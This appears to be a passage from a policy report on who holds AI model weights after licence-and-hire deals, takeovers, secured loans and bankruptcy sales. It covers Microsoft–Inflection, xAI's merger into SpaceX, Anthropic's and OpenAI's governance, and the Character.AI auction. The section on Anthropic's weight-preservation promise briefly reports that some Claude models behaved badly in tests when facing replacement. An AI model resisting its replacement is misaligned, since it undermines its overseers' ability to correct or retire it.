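After establishing that it had jurisdiction, the CMA asked whether the deal would substantially reduce competition in consumer chatbots or in the underlying models. Inflection's Pi ranked tenth among the 14 chatbots in the data, well behind the ninth, and its share wasn't growing. Inflection believed it led the field in emotional intelligence, meaning a chatbot's ability to respond to a user's feelings. Most rivals had not looked closely at Pi, and some thought other chatbots were just as good at this. Microsoft rarely mentioned Inflection as a competitor in its internal documents.

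Inflection's plans to sell models to businesses were at an early stage. The CMA spoke to potential customers, and none named a feature that set Inflection's models apart. The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 without starting a longer investigation.

The CMA's finding that Inflection was a weak competitor does not show that its weights were safe to leave with a depleted company. A model that fails to win users can still be useful to someone who wants to run it without safeguards. Competitors told the CMA that customers look for safety and security in a chatbot. But the CMA's job in a merger case is to protect competition, so its published decision does not consider where copies of the weights were or who protected them.

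The timing would also have been a problem for a security review. The CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), the official case page, dates the investigation's formal start to 16 July, almost four months after Microsoft announced the deal. By then the staff had moved and Microsoft could have copied any files covered by the licence.

### The deals that followed

Google's deal with Character.AI, which ran a popular service for chatting with invented characters, is the closest parallel to Microsoft's deal with Inflection. On 2 August 2024 Character.AI announced that its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, would return to Google with some of the research team. About 30 of its roughly 130 employees left. Google received a non-exclusive licence to the company's existing language-model technology. The Wall Street Journal later put the price at $2.7 billion, much of which went to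 buying out investors.

Character.AI kept its service, most of its staff and its own copy of the models. It also said it would make more use of other developers' models, so its own would become less important to the business.

The table compares the main deals. Prices are reported or announced figures, except for Groq's, which comes from Nvidia's accounts. "Frontier weights" refers to the smaller company's models at the time of the deal.

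| Deal | Price | What the larger company licensed | Who left | What became of the smaller company | Frontier weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection, March 2024 | $650m | Models and other technology | Almost all staff | Turned to business customers | Close to the frontier |
| Amazon–Adept, June 2024 | About $330m | Models, software agents and some data | Founders and about 66% of staff | Continued with a much smaller team | No |
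| Google–Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7bn | Language-model technology | Both founders and about 30 staff | Kept its chatbot service | Probably not |
| Amazon–Covariant, August 2024 | About $400m | Robotics models | Three founders and about a quarter of staff | Kept serving warehouse customers | No |
| Meta–Scale AI, June 2025 | Over $14bn for a 49% stake | No model licence; Scale AI mainly prepared training data | Chief executive and other key staff | Lost major customers and cut jobs | No |
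| Google–Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4bn | Coding technology | Chief executive, a co-founder and the research team | Cognition AI bought the rest | No |
| Nvidia–Groq, December 2025 | $17bn | Chip designs | Founder, president and other staff | Still operates separately | No |
| Google–Hume AI, January 2026 | Undisclosed | Voice technology | Chief executive and about seven engineers | Continued under a new chief executive | No |

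The amounts have grown quickly, but the largest deals did not involve language models. Nvidia also paid more than $900 million in September 2025 to license networking technology from Enfabrica and hire its chief executive. These hardware deals are useful evidence about merger law and what happens to the smaller company, but not about who holds model weights. No deal in the table clearly transferred a frontier model's weights, though Inflection's came closest.

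In July 2025, Google licensed Windsurf's technology and hired its research team. Cognition AI, another developer of coding tools, bought the remaining company the same month. Windsurf had released small coding models of its own. A company with a dangerous model could be sold just as quickly after a licensing deal, and the buyer might be less well known than the licensee.

Some large buyers still acquire companies outright. According to PYMNTS, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.9 billion. Most of the weights on the site are already public, so who holds them matters less than it would in the purchase of a developer that keeps its weights private.

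### What Nvidia's accounts add

Public companies have to explain to their shareholders any large payments they make, so their filings can be used to check press reports. The first reports of the Groq deal put it at $20 billion. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) cites Nvidia's annual report for payments of $13.0 billion at closing and another $4.0 billion within a year. The press figure was about 18% higher than this $17.0 billion total, and the reported prices of the other deals could be wrong by as much or more.

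Nvidia valued Groq's developed technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that the buyer cannot assign to particular assets. Goodwill includes the value of a trained workforce. On these figures, about 85% of the price was for something other than the technology. American accounting rules let a company record goodwill only when it has acquired a business, so Nvidia's accountants seem to have concluded that the Groq deal was such an acquisition, much as the CMA did about Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

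Financial accounts don't list the files that a licensee received, the servers that hold them or the people who have passwords. The licence would contain some of that information, but it is a private contract, and most of the smaller companies are private and publish no accounts. In March 2026, nearly three months after the Groq deal was announced, Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) still did not have its terms. They wrote to Nvidia to ask for them, including who would own Groq's chip designs and whether other companies could still license them.

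### Merger filings in the United States

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires American companies to notify the government before most large mergers and wait while officials review the deal. The duty applies to purchases of voting shares, assets, and interests in businesses that aren't corporations. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) explains that a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers does not clearly fit any of these categories, so companies often do not file. Colorado and Washington State now require their own filings for certain deals, but these accompany a federal filing, so a deal that needs no federal filing generally needs no state filing either.

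The senators rely on a federal regulation that requires the agencies to disregard any transaction or device used to avoid the duty to file, and to apply the law to the substance of the deal. Warren and her colleagues call these arrangements de facto mergers and have asked the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law. It is hard to prove why the companies chose the structure, because a large company could say that it wanted the engineers, had no use for the rest of the business, and took a licence to avoid being sued.

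The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation of the Inflection deal in 2024 and made informal inquiries about Adept. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, took up the subject again in January 2026. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) notes that officials are concerned about the missing filings and also that such a deal can remove a young competitor even if nobody buys it. Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026) reports that the FTC's top antitrust official said in March that the deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting.

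Ferguson told MLex (2026) that by June the FTC was learning of more of these deals before they closed. It was also studying whether its legal tools were adequate and had asked for public comments. He urged companies to file normally, saying they no longer needed clever structures because the agency would treat them fairly. Goodwin reports that he partly blamed the previous administration's hostility to mergers for the trend. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq deals all happened after that administration had left office.

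The Justice Department has been investigating Google's deal with Character.AI since at least May 2025. It is also examining whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid review (Stanciuc, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, September 2026). Reuters reports that the Nvidia investigation began soon after the deal was announced and that the department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information (*DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports*, 2026). The department had reached no conclusion by September. PYMNTS reports that the department could seek a financial penalty but is unlikely to try to reverse the deal.

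A penalty might make little difference, because the maximum for failing to file is roughly $53,000 a day. Over a full year that comes to about $19 million, or 0.1% of what Nvidia paid. Goodwin found no American enforcement action against any of these deals by mid-2026, and suggests that the agencies may expect to lose such cases without evidence of deliberate evasion.

### The gap in European merger control

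The European Commission agreed with the CMA that Microsoft and Inflection had in effect merged, but it could not act because the deal was too small for the EU's notification thresholds and no member state had received a filing. According to IEU Monitoring (2024), the Commission therefore invited national authorities to refer the case under Article 22 of the EU merger regulation, and seven did.

On 3 September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail, that a national authority can refer a deal to the European Commission only if it has the power to review the deal itself. The Dutch authority, ACM, said it had to withdraw its request because it had no power over deals below its own thresholds, and all seven authorities that had asked for a referral withdrew. The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says*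 (2024) reported that the Commission took no decision but still described the agreements as a structural change in the market.

Germany's cartel office reached a similar result that November. It decided that hiring nearly all of Inflection's staff and licensing its technology could count as a merger. The office can review some deals based on their price, even if the smaller company has hardly any revenue, but it found that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for this deal to qualify.

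Nvidia has challenged the European Commission's review of its purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli AI company. Italy used a special power to call in the deal, although it fell below the usual thresholds, and then referred it to the Commission. A court heard the case in March 2026. If the Commission wins, countries with similar powers could refer future deals like Inflection's.

The Commission also published draft merger guidelines in April and planned to adopt them by the end of the year. Under the draft, if certain conditions are met, the Commission would presume that buying a small, innovative company is harmless. According to Goodwin, the presumption would not cover purchases by the largest company in a market or by the "gatekeepers" that the EU regulates as dominant platforms, which include Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. But the guidelines cover how the Commission judges a merger once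 it has jurisdiction, and jurisdiction was the obstacle in the Inflection case.

### The copy that stays behind

Supporters of licence-and-hire deals can argue that without Microsoft's deal, Inflection might have run out of cash and put its weights up for auction. Inflection had few users, and Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for new models. The deal repaid investors, gave the researchers the money to continue, and left Pi running. An Nvidia spokesperson similarly defended the Groq deal, saying it rewards entrepreneurs, promotes innovation and benefits consumers.

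This is a reasonable business defence of the deals, and it applies in part to safety too. If a second company is going to hold a model's weights, a large one with a security team is better than a shell company. An orderly deal also gives the smaller company money to protect its own copy, if the money doesn't all go to investors.

However, the smaller company still has the weights. Warren and Blumenthal argue that Groq's technology will be worth less to other licensees once the people who improve it have left. A model also loses value when its developers leave, so the company may license or sell the weights cheaply while they are still dangerous. Investors who have got their money back may have little interest in paying for security or supervising a later sale.

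These deals can severely damage the smaller company. Scale AI laid off 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors within weeks of Meta's investment, and Google, its largest customer, cut ties. Warren and colleagues quote an investor who compared it to a "gutted fish". Scale AI had no frontier model, but a developer that lost staff and customers that quickly would have trouble guarding one. If the developer later went bankrupt, the licensee could probably keep using its copy under section 365(n), while the court sold the original to someone else.

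An outright purchase would usually be better for custody, because the buyer would control every copy the smaller company held, including old snapshots, and could delete those it did not need. If companies choose licence-and-hire deals to avoid merger review, as American officials suspect, merger law has the unintended effect of leaving more weights with weakened companies. Ferguson's promise of a fair review could help, but blocking more mergers without also reviewing licences and hiring could make the problem worse.

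The large company is also well placed to reduce the risk. Microsoft was Inflection's licensee and lender, and it employed the engineers whose help Inflection needed. It could therefore have insisted on security standards or on a say in who bought the weights next. No such condition appears in the published decision, though the redacted parts could contain one.

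## Takeovers, investors and lenders at the frontier labs

Unlike most of the start-ups in licence-and-hire deals, the leading labs have frontier models, and several have already faced a change of owner or investor. In 2024 the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold its shares in Anthropic, in 2025 OpenAI turned down a $97.4 billion bid, and in 2026 xAI became part of the rocket company SpaceX. No lab is known to have handed its weights to a new owner in any of these cases. Contracts and filings are still the best evidence of who could refuse a buyer and who else would have rights to the models if control changed.

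### SpaceX and xAI

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX acquired X.AI Holdings, which owned both the lab that makes the Grok models and the social network X. Gerut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* that this was the value of the two companies combined. According to SpaceX's share-offering document, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the companies merged by exchanging shares, and xAI became a wholly owned subsidiary. The companies that developed Grok therefore continued to exist, and the deal did not require anyone to move the model files. Elon Musk had majority voting control of both sides before the deal and kept it afterwards.

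Because Musk already controlled both SpaceX and xAI, SpaceX's accountants treated the merger as a reorganisation. They combined the companies' existing book values and recorded no new goodwill or other intangible assets. Nvidia valued Groq's technology at $2.5 billion in its accounts, but the merger produced no such figure for Grok. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports an investor group's complaint about missing information on xAI, including whether SpaceX had considered testing its assets for a fall in value.

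The merger also helped xAI financially. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes a company with billions of dollars in debt and little revenue. SpaceX's AI division, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. A richer parent makes a forced sale of Grok less likely, but it also exposes the model to the financial risks of a rocket and satellite business. In March 2026 SpaceX borrowed $20 billion, and X.AI LLC, one of the lab's companies, guaranteed the loan. While such a guarantee lasts, lenders could have a claim against the lab if trouble in the rocket business led SpaceX to default.

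SpaceX has since listed its shares on Nasdaq, but a hostile bidder could not get Grok by buying them, because Musk's Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. With some exceptions, those shares convert to ordinary one-vote shares if Musk transfers them, so an outsider generally couldn't buy control from him either. This protects the weights from outsiders as long as Musk keeps the shares and doesn't want to sell the models, but it doesn't limit what he does with the weights.

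### The bid for OpenAI's nonprofit

On 10 February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The group included xAI, a direct competitor. The assets included control of the commercial company that built the models, so a purchase would have let the bidders direct OpenAI's engineers without moving the weights to other servers.

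OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly dismissed the offer the same day. Two days later, Musk's lawyers told a court that he would withdraw the bid if the board preserved the charity's mission and stopped preparing to sell its assets. OpenAI was then planning a restructuring in which the nonprofit would give up control, so the bid put pressure on the board over the value of that control. The board unanimously rejected the bid on 14 February, and its chairman, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale.

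The board could refuse easily because a nonprofit has no shareholders. A bidder for a listed company can offer to buy shares directly from investors, even if the directors object. Musk's group could approach only the board, whose legal duty was to the charity's mission. A bankrupt lab's board, which answers to creditors, would have much less freedom to refuse a bid.

The refusal looks reasonable on price too. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control, and in October it completed a different restructuring. OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in the new company at about $135 billion, which implies a valuation of $500 billion for the whole company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%, worth about $130 billion at that valuation. That is a third more than Musk's group had offered, and the Foundation kept control.

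### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring. It made several commitments to them in October 2025. The charity, the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the directors of the commercial company, OpenAI Group, and can remove them. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the Delaware attorney general receives advance notice of significant governance changes.

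None of the undertakings the attorneys general announced specifically covers selling weights. The rule about safety and security is the most useful, because the choice of who gets a frontier model is arguably a security matter. If a court agreed, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore price when comparing two bidders, which is nearly the opposite of what bankruptcy judges usually expect. OpenAI could reply that a sale is a commercial decision with some security aspects. It is also unclear whether the committee would have power over a private sale to one buyer, because such a sale may not count as a "release".

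The undertakings would probably be weakest in an insolvency. If OpenAI Group entered Chapter 11, its directors would still run it but would also owe duties to the creditors. In Chapter 7, a trustee whom the Foundation could not appoint or remove would replace them. An attorney general could invoke the exception that lets governments enforce public-safety rules during a bankruptcy and ask the court to hold the estate to the undertakings. The trustee would answer that the undertakings concerned the company's governance and did not restrict who may own its property. No court has decided a case like this.

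### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Any new owner of OpenAI would also find that Microsoft has extensive rights to its models. OpenAI says the October 2025 agreement gives Microsoft intellectual property rights to models and products through 2032. These rights include models developed after artificial general intelligence (AGI) is reached, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies planned to have an expert panel verify that AGI had been reached.

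The agreement has different terms for research. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI's announcement includes models meant only for internal use or research in this category. According to the announcement, research rights otherwise exclude model architecture, weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft keeps its rights to all of those. The natural reading is that Microsoft has rights to the weights of released models through 2032, but its rights to the weights of unreleased models, which are the most sensitive, end sooner.

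The companies revised the agreement in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention weights, research rights or the AGI panel, so it is unclear whether the October terms on these survive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that the company would "fully exploit" its access to OpenAI's frontier models, according to eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*.

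Microsoft very probably has its own usable copy of some OpenAI models, since it has sold them through its Azure cloud for years, but its right to use the weights does not prove this. In November 2023, during Altman's brief dismissal by OpenAI's board, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

If OpenAI changed hands, this licence would normally stay in force unless the private contract has a change-of-control term. In a bankruptcy, section 365(n) would probably let Microsoft keep using the existing models even if a trustee rejected the licence and sold the weights to someone else. The public announcements don't cover what Microsoft must do with any copies when the licence ends.

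The April revision may also increase the number of copies of the weights. OpenAI can now offer all its products through any cloud provider, and each additional provider that runs a model needs the weights on its machines. The licence is also no longer exclusive, so OpenAI is freer to license the models to others. These changes are good for competition among cloud companies, but a future trustee would have to search more places for copies of the weights.

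The October announcement suggests that an investor's contract can restrict who receives weights. It says OpenAI may now release open-weight models that meet "requisite capability criteria", which apparently required Microsoft's agreement. Neither announcement mentions a Microsoft veto over the sale of OpenAI.

### FTX's shares in Anthropic

Before FTX collapsed in November 2022, it had bought about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million. Its estate sold the shares in 2024 to repay customers. The first and larger sale, in March, raised about $884 million. The biggest buyer, an investment company owned by the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, agreed to pay about $500 million. The Block reports that the trading firm Jane Street paid $100 million for 3.3 million shares and that funds managed by Fidelity paid $50 million, subject to court approval. The estate sold the rest that summer for about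 $450 million, bringing its total to more than two and a half times what FTX had paid.

Saudi investors were not among the buyers. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* attributes their exclusion to Anthropic and to national security concerns, whereas The Block attributes it to FTX. Both outlets drew on the same CNBC report, which relied on anonymous sources. Their accounts are compatible if Anthropic objected and the estate's bankers then left Saudi investors out. CNBC also reported that Anthropic's founders had a right to challenge prospective buyers.

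FTX's estate held shares in Anthropic, reportedly without voting rights, but never held any of its weights. Buyers of the shares received a claim on Anthropic's future profits, but no right to see the model files or instruct the people who guarded them. The sale is therefore a poor precedent for an auction of weights. Anthropic was healthy when FTX, its shareholder, failed, although the sale is sometimes described as a frontier lab passing through bankruptcy.

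The case shows that a private lab can sometimes keep out an investor it distrusts, even when the seller is under court supervision and wants the best price. Private companies often write limits on transfer into their share agreements, and a buyer of a minority stake wants good relations with the company. The veto seems to have cost FTX's creditors little, because many other buyers wanted the shares. A judge might have been less willing to accept the veto if a Saudi fund had been the only bidder.

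If Anthropic went bankrupt, a shareholder agreement would not let it choose who buys its weights, because the agreement would restrict only its shares. Anthropic also largely lost the power to choose its shareholders when it went public in November 2026. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy the listed shares, including a foreign fund that the founders would once have refused, so Anthropic now depends on limiting what shareholders can do.

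### Votes and directors at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, set out the terms of its public offering. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of common stock, of which the public can buy one. Seven co-founders belong to Founder LLC, which owns the only Class F share. That share gives them 50.1% of the votes, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

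A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and with no financial interest in the company. The trustees hold another special class of stock, Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this stock originally let them elect a number of directors that would increase over time. By the time of the offering, they could elect most of the board, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

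Together these terms are a strong defence against an unwanted takeover. Under Delaware law, a merger normally needs approval from the board and then a majority of the votes. Even a bidder that bought every listed share would therefore have to persuade the directors, most of whom the Trust chose, and then the founders. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh its stated mission against the price.

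Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. If he is right, the Trust might elect competent directors with no particular view on who should hold the weights.

The voting terms also have much less effect when the weights change hands without a takeover. The table shows this by applying the general rules of Delaware and bankruptcy law to Anthropic's structure.

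| Event | Founders' votes | Directors chosen by the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of all the listed shares | Keep control with the founders | Stay in place |
| Merger | Can block it | Can block it |
| Non-exclusive licence of one model | No vote needed | Can refuse it, if it reaches the board |
| Sale in Chapter 11 | Usually no vote | Propose the buyer, but a judge must approve |
| Sale in Chapter 7 | No vote | Replaced by a bankruptcy trustee |
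| Foreclosure by a secured lender | No vote | Can refuse only when the company takes the loan |

The special share was designed for a company that can pay its debts. The founders' control is weakest in bankruptcy because a court-approved sale under section 363 generally doesn't need a shareholder vote.

### Loans that might reach the weights

A lender can acquire weights if the borrower pledged them as collateral and then defaults. The clearest possible case at a frontier lab is the $5 billion that xAI borrowed in June 2025. *xAI $2 billion term loan facility*, a notice by the law firm Davis Polk about its own work, describes a senior secured first-lien loan to X.AI LLC, which gave the lenders first claim on whatever assets xAI had pledged. The firm's notice about its work on the other $3 billion, *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering*, gives the interest rate as 12.5%.

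Neither notice lists the collateral for the June 2025 debt, and SpaceX's offering document names only the companies that guaranteed it. The document does describe the collateral for other debts in the group. A small xAI credit line was secured on financial securities, and loans to the social network X had a first claim on substantially all the assets of X and its subsidiaries, which had a book value of $42.1 billion.

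The public record therefore doesn't show whether xAI pledged Grok's weights, though it may well have. Lenders to a company with heavy losses often demand a claim on nearly everything it owns, and wording similar to the X loans' would probably cover weights as intangible property. But the lenders may have relied mainly on equipment as collateral. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the time that several other AI companies had borrowed against their graphics cards. Chips are easier to value than a model, and a lender can sell repossessed ones to almost any data centre.

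Any claim lenders had on Grok ended within about nine months. In March 2026 SpaceX used a new, unsecured $20 billion loan to repay the June 2025 debt and most of X's loans. Under the penalties in the offering document, repaying xAI's $5 billion early would have cost about $250 million extra. In June SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds, also unsecured (SpaceX, 2026). An unsecured lender can sue for its money and share in what a bankruptcy sale raises, but it cannot seize the weights or use its debt to bid for them at auction.

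Unsecured lenders can still influence a sale through the promises they demand. The $20 billion loan prohibited SpaceX from disposing of its Starlink satellite assets or other material businesses to anyone outside the group. That would probably have stopped SpaceX from selling the whole AI business, though not from licensing a copy of one model. SpaceX had to repay the loan with money from its share offering and some later borrowing, so the restriction was likely to be short-lived.

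Loans secured on equipment can also affect who holds a model's weights, even if the contract never mentions a model. In November 2025 an xAI subsidiary sold about $4.5 billion of computing infrastructure and leased it back. If a lab stops paying on a deal like this, the owner of the machines may be entitled to retrieve them. Chips lose what is in their working memory when the power goes off, but the storage drives beside them keep their data. The owner would have no right to use a model left on those drives, but might be able to if the lab had not encrypted or erased them. The lab might fail to do so if it was laying off the staff who knew how.

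### How remote insolvency looks

These risks are not urgent for the leading labs, given their finances in late 2026. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed for its offering, by Mowshowitz's reading, and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to net about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private share sale, which would bring the total to about $248 billion, before any spending in between.

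Against that, Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than three times the cash, and expects it to need more. The bills will come due over several years, and revenue should pay many of them. But commitments this large make a company more vulnerable to a fall in sales.

Anthropic's suppliers Google and Broadcom also own shares in it and offer it financing, an unusual combination of roles. Google bought about $10 billion of shares in the private sale, which reduced the further financing Anthropic can request from Google to $10 billion. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers to finance payments for it, and bought about $1 billion of shares. Both companies would have strong reasons to keep Anthropic running in a crisis. If Anthropic failed anyway, they could be both its main creditors and natural bidders for its models.

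SpaceX had $23.7 billion in cash and short-term securities at the end of March 2026 and $29.1 billion of debt, with no principal due until late August 2027. Its AI division had an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter. An independent lab would struggle to sustain such losses. SpaceX has since raised far more money from investors. OpenAI's finances are harder to judge from its agreements, but in October 2025 it committed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft could be its shareholder, cloud host, licensee and one of its largest creditors at the same time.

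Weaker developers are more likely to fail first. However, a lab's strong balance sheet at the time of an offering is a poor predictor of its finances ten years later, and some of the labs' promises about weights are meant to last that long.

### Anthropic's promise to keep old weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of models in significant internal use from then on. The promise lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Anthropic made it partly because some users are attached to particular models, researchers can learn from old ones, and the models themselves might have interests that matter morally. Some Claude models had also behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and Anthropic hoped that preservation would make retirement less threatening to them.

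The promise covers only preservation. It does not restrict who may hold the files or commit Anthropic to keeping the only copy, refusing to sell one, or choosing a secure successor. It also does not define when the company's lifetime ends. The promise would presumably continue if a buyer kept Anthropic as a subsidiary, but it might not if the buyer merged the company out of existence. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, the company could exist on paper long after a trustee had sold every model.

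A public promise of this kind probably would not bind a trustee or a buyer of the weights. A buyer could resell an old model or delete it to avoid having to guard it. Anthropic could have promised to delete the weights at dissolution, but this would defeat the purpose of preserving them, and creditors would object to destroying anything they could sell. It could instead arrange in advance for an archive to take the weights. That would preserve them, but it would add another holder whose security would need checking.

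Preserving weights also leaves a future bankruptcy estate with more to protect. If Anthropic had retired twenty models of two terabytes each, they would all fit on two 20-terabyte hard drives. Most would have little commercial value by then, so a trustee would have no money set aside to protect them and might accept almost any offer. But the promise also covers models in internal use, and an unreleased one could still be more capable than any other model.

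## The Character.AI bankruptcy sale

Insolvency is a distant risk for the leading labs, but Character.AI, the chatbot company that licensed its technology to Google in 2024, filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026. Judge Brendan Shannon is hearing the case, *In re Character Technologies, Inc.*, No. 26-11603, in Delaware. The company is selling its models and their weights along with almost everything else it owns, so the case shows how a bankruptcy court handles weights at each step of a sale. The hearing on whether to approve the sale was set for 7 and 8 December, so the court had not ruled as of 6 December.

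### Why the company filed

Character.AI spent about $10 million a month on computing power in 2025, while its revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. By the time it filed for bankruptcy, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It also faced investigations by American states and foreign regulators, and lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children towards self-harm and suicide.

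*Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026), one of the trade publication PPC Land's reports on the court filings, puts the company's cash at $59.4 million, or roughly seven months of losses. That was enough to keep paying for its servers while it looked for a buyer, but a lab that waited longer to file for bankruptcy might not have enough.

*Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's banker blamed the lawsuits and investigations for the poor response to its search for a buyer before the bankruptcy. More bidders came forward once the company was in court, partly because a section 363 sale protects buyers from old claims.

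### Disney's licence

Disney had already arranged to take most of the staff. On 18 September it signed an agreement with Character.AI for exclusive talks, and by mid-October had paid the company $7.5 million. By the time the company filed for bankruptcy, 66 of its 86 employees had left for Disney, and 18 remained to run the app.

*Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* (Rijo, 2026) reports the terms. Disney estimated that about 65 employees would cost $60 million a year in pay. It also set up a $30 million pool for those who stayed, and put the three-year total at about $180 million. That total must be rough, since three years' pay alone comes to $180 million. This money goes directly to the employees, so the company's creditors have a claim only on the $20 million that Disney offered the company.

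For that $20 million, Disney gets a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the company's technology and some of its legal claims. The licence covers nine patents and the code for training the models, running them and keeping them safe. It does not cover the finished models, the app, the brand or the users' conversations. If the legal claims include any over the hiring, they would serve the same purpose as the waiver Microsoft bought from Inflection.

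The Character.AI sale is a licence-and-hire deal inside a bankruptcy, and the court process made it far more public than Microsoft's deal with Inflection. The company had to file the contract, offer the same assets to other bidders and ask a judge to approve the result. However, most of the team was hired away before the company filed for bankruptcy and a court became involved.

Disney's decision to leave out the finished models suggests that it valued the code and the people more. It may also have wanted to avoid models that Character.AI had trained on children's conversations. Character.AI expected to close the app if no other buyer appeared. The weights would then have stayed with an estate that had few employees and no further use for them.

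Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposed bidding rules. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Disney kept its $700,000 break-up fee, payable if another bidder won. A rival for the same licence had to offer at least $21.7 million, enough to cover that fee and a further $1 million. Judge Shannon entered the bidding order on 4 November. According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), bids were due on 24 November, which gave outsiders 20 days to study the company and make an offer.

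### A bidder formed the day before

The order also let Character.AI choose an opening bidder for the assets outside Disney's licence. On 14 November it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a Delaware company that had existed for one day. The company offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take over some of Character.AI's liabilities. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the list of assets filed with the court includes all the AI models and their weights.

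Smirks and Pangs looked much like the shell company in the invented auction. It was new, its owners were unknown, and it was buying assets rather than shares. The bidding rules would have made it the approved opening bidder without a hearing if nobody had objected within four days.

On 19 November Character.AI asked the court for permission to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. The company argued that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy and affect its ability to compete in AI (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The request had some legal basis, because although bankruptcy filings are normally public, section 107 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a judge protect confidential commercial information.

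The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder only on condition that the company name the backer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. According to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, the bidder's sole owner is Octave Fund I, a venture fund that Octave Advisors manages.

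This shows that a bankruptcy judge can make an anonymous bidder reveal its backer without any special law about AI. The judge could do so early because Smirks and Pangs wanted approval as opening bidder, with a $350,000 break-up fee. If a bidder first appeared at the auction, the judge might have to wait until the sale hearing to ask.

The disclosure also covered only the fund and its manager, so the public still doesn't know whose money the fund invests. The attorneys general complained that the sale contract allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn. A passive foreign investor in an American-run fund generally would not give CFIUS jurisdiction. Knowing the backer's name also doesn't show whether the backer can protect the weights.

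### The auction

Character.AI held the auction on 1 December and announced the results the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the chatbot business with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Immersive Holdings, the backup bidder, offered $22.5 million in cash plus other forms of payment, and will be entitled to buy the business if the first sale falls through. Disney won its licence at the original $20 million. Character.AI expects to complete both deals on about 31 December if the judge approves them.

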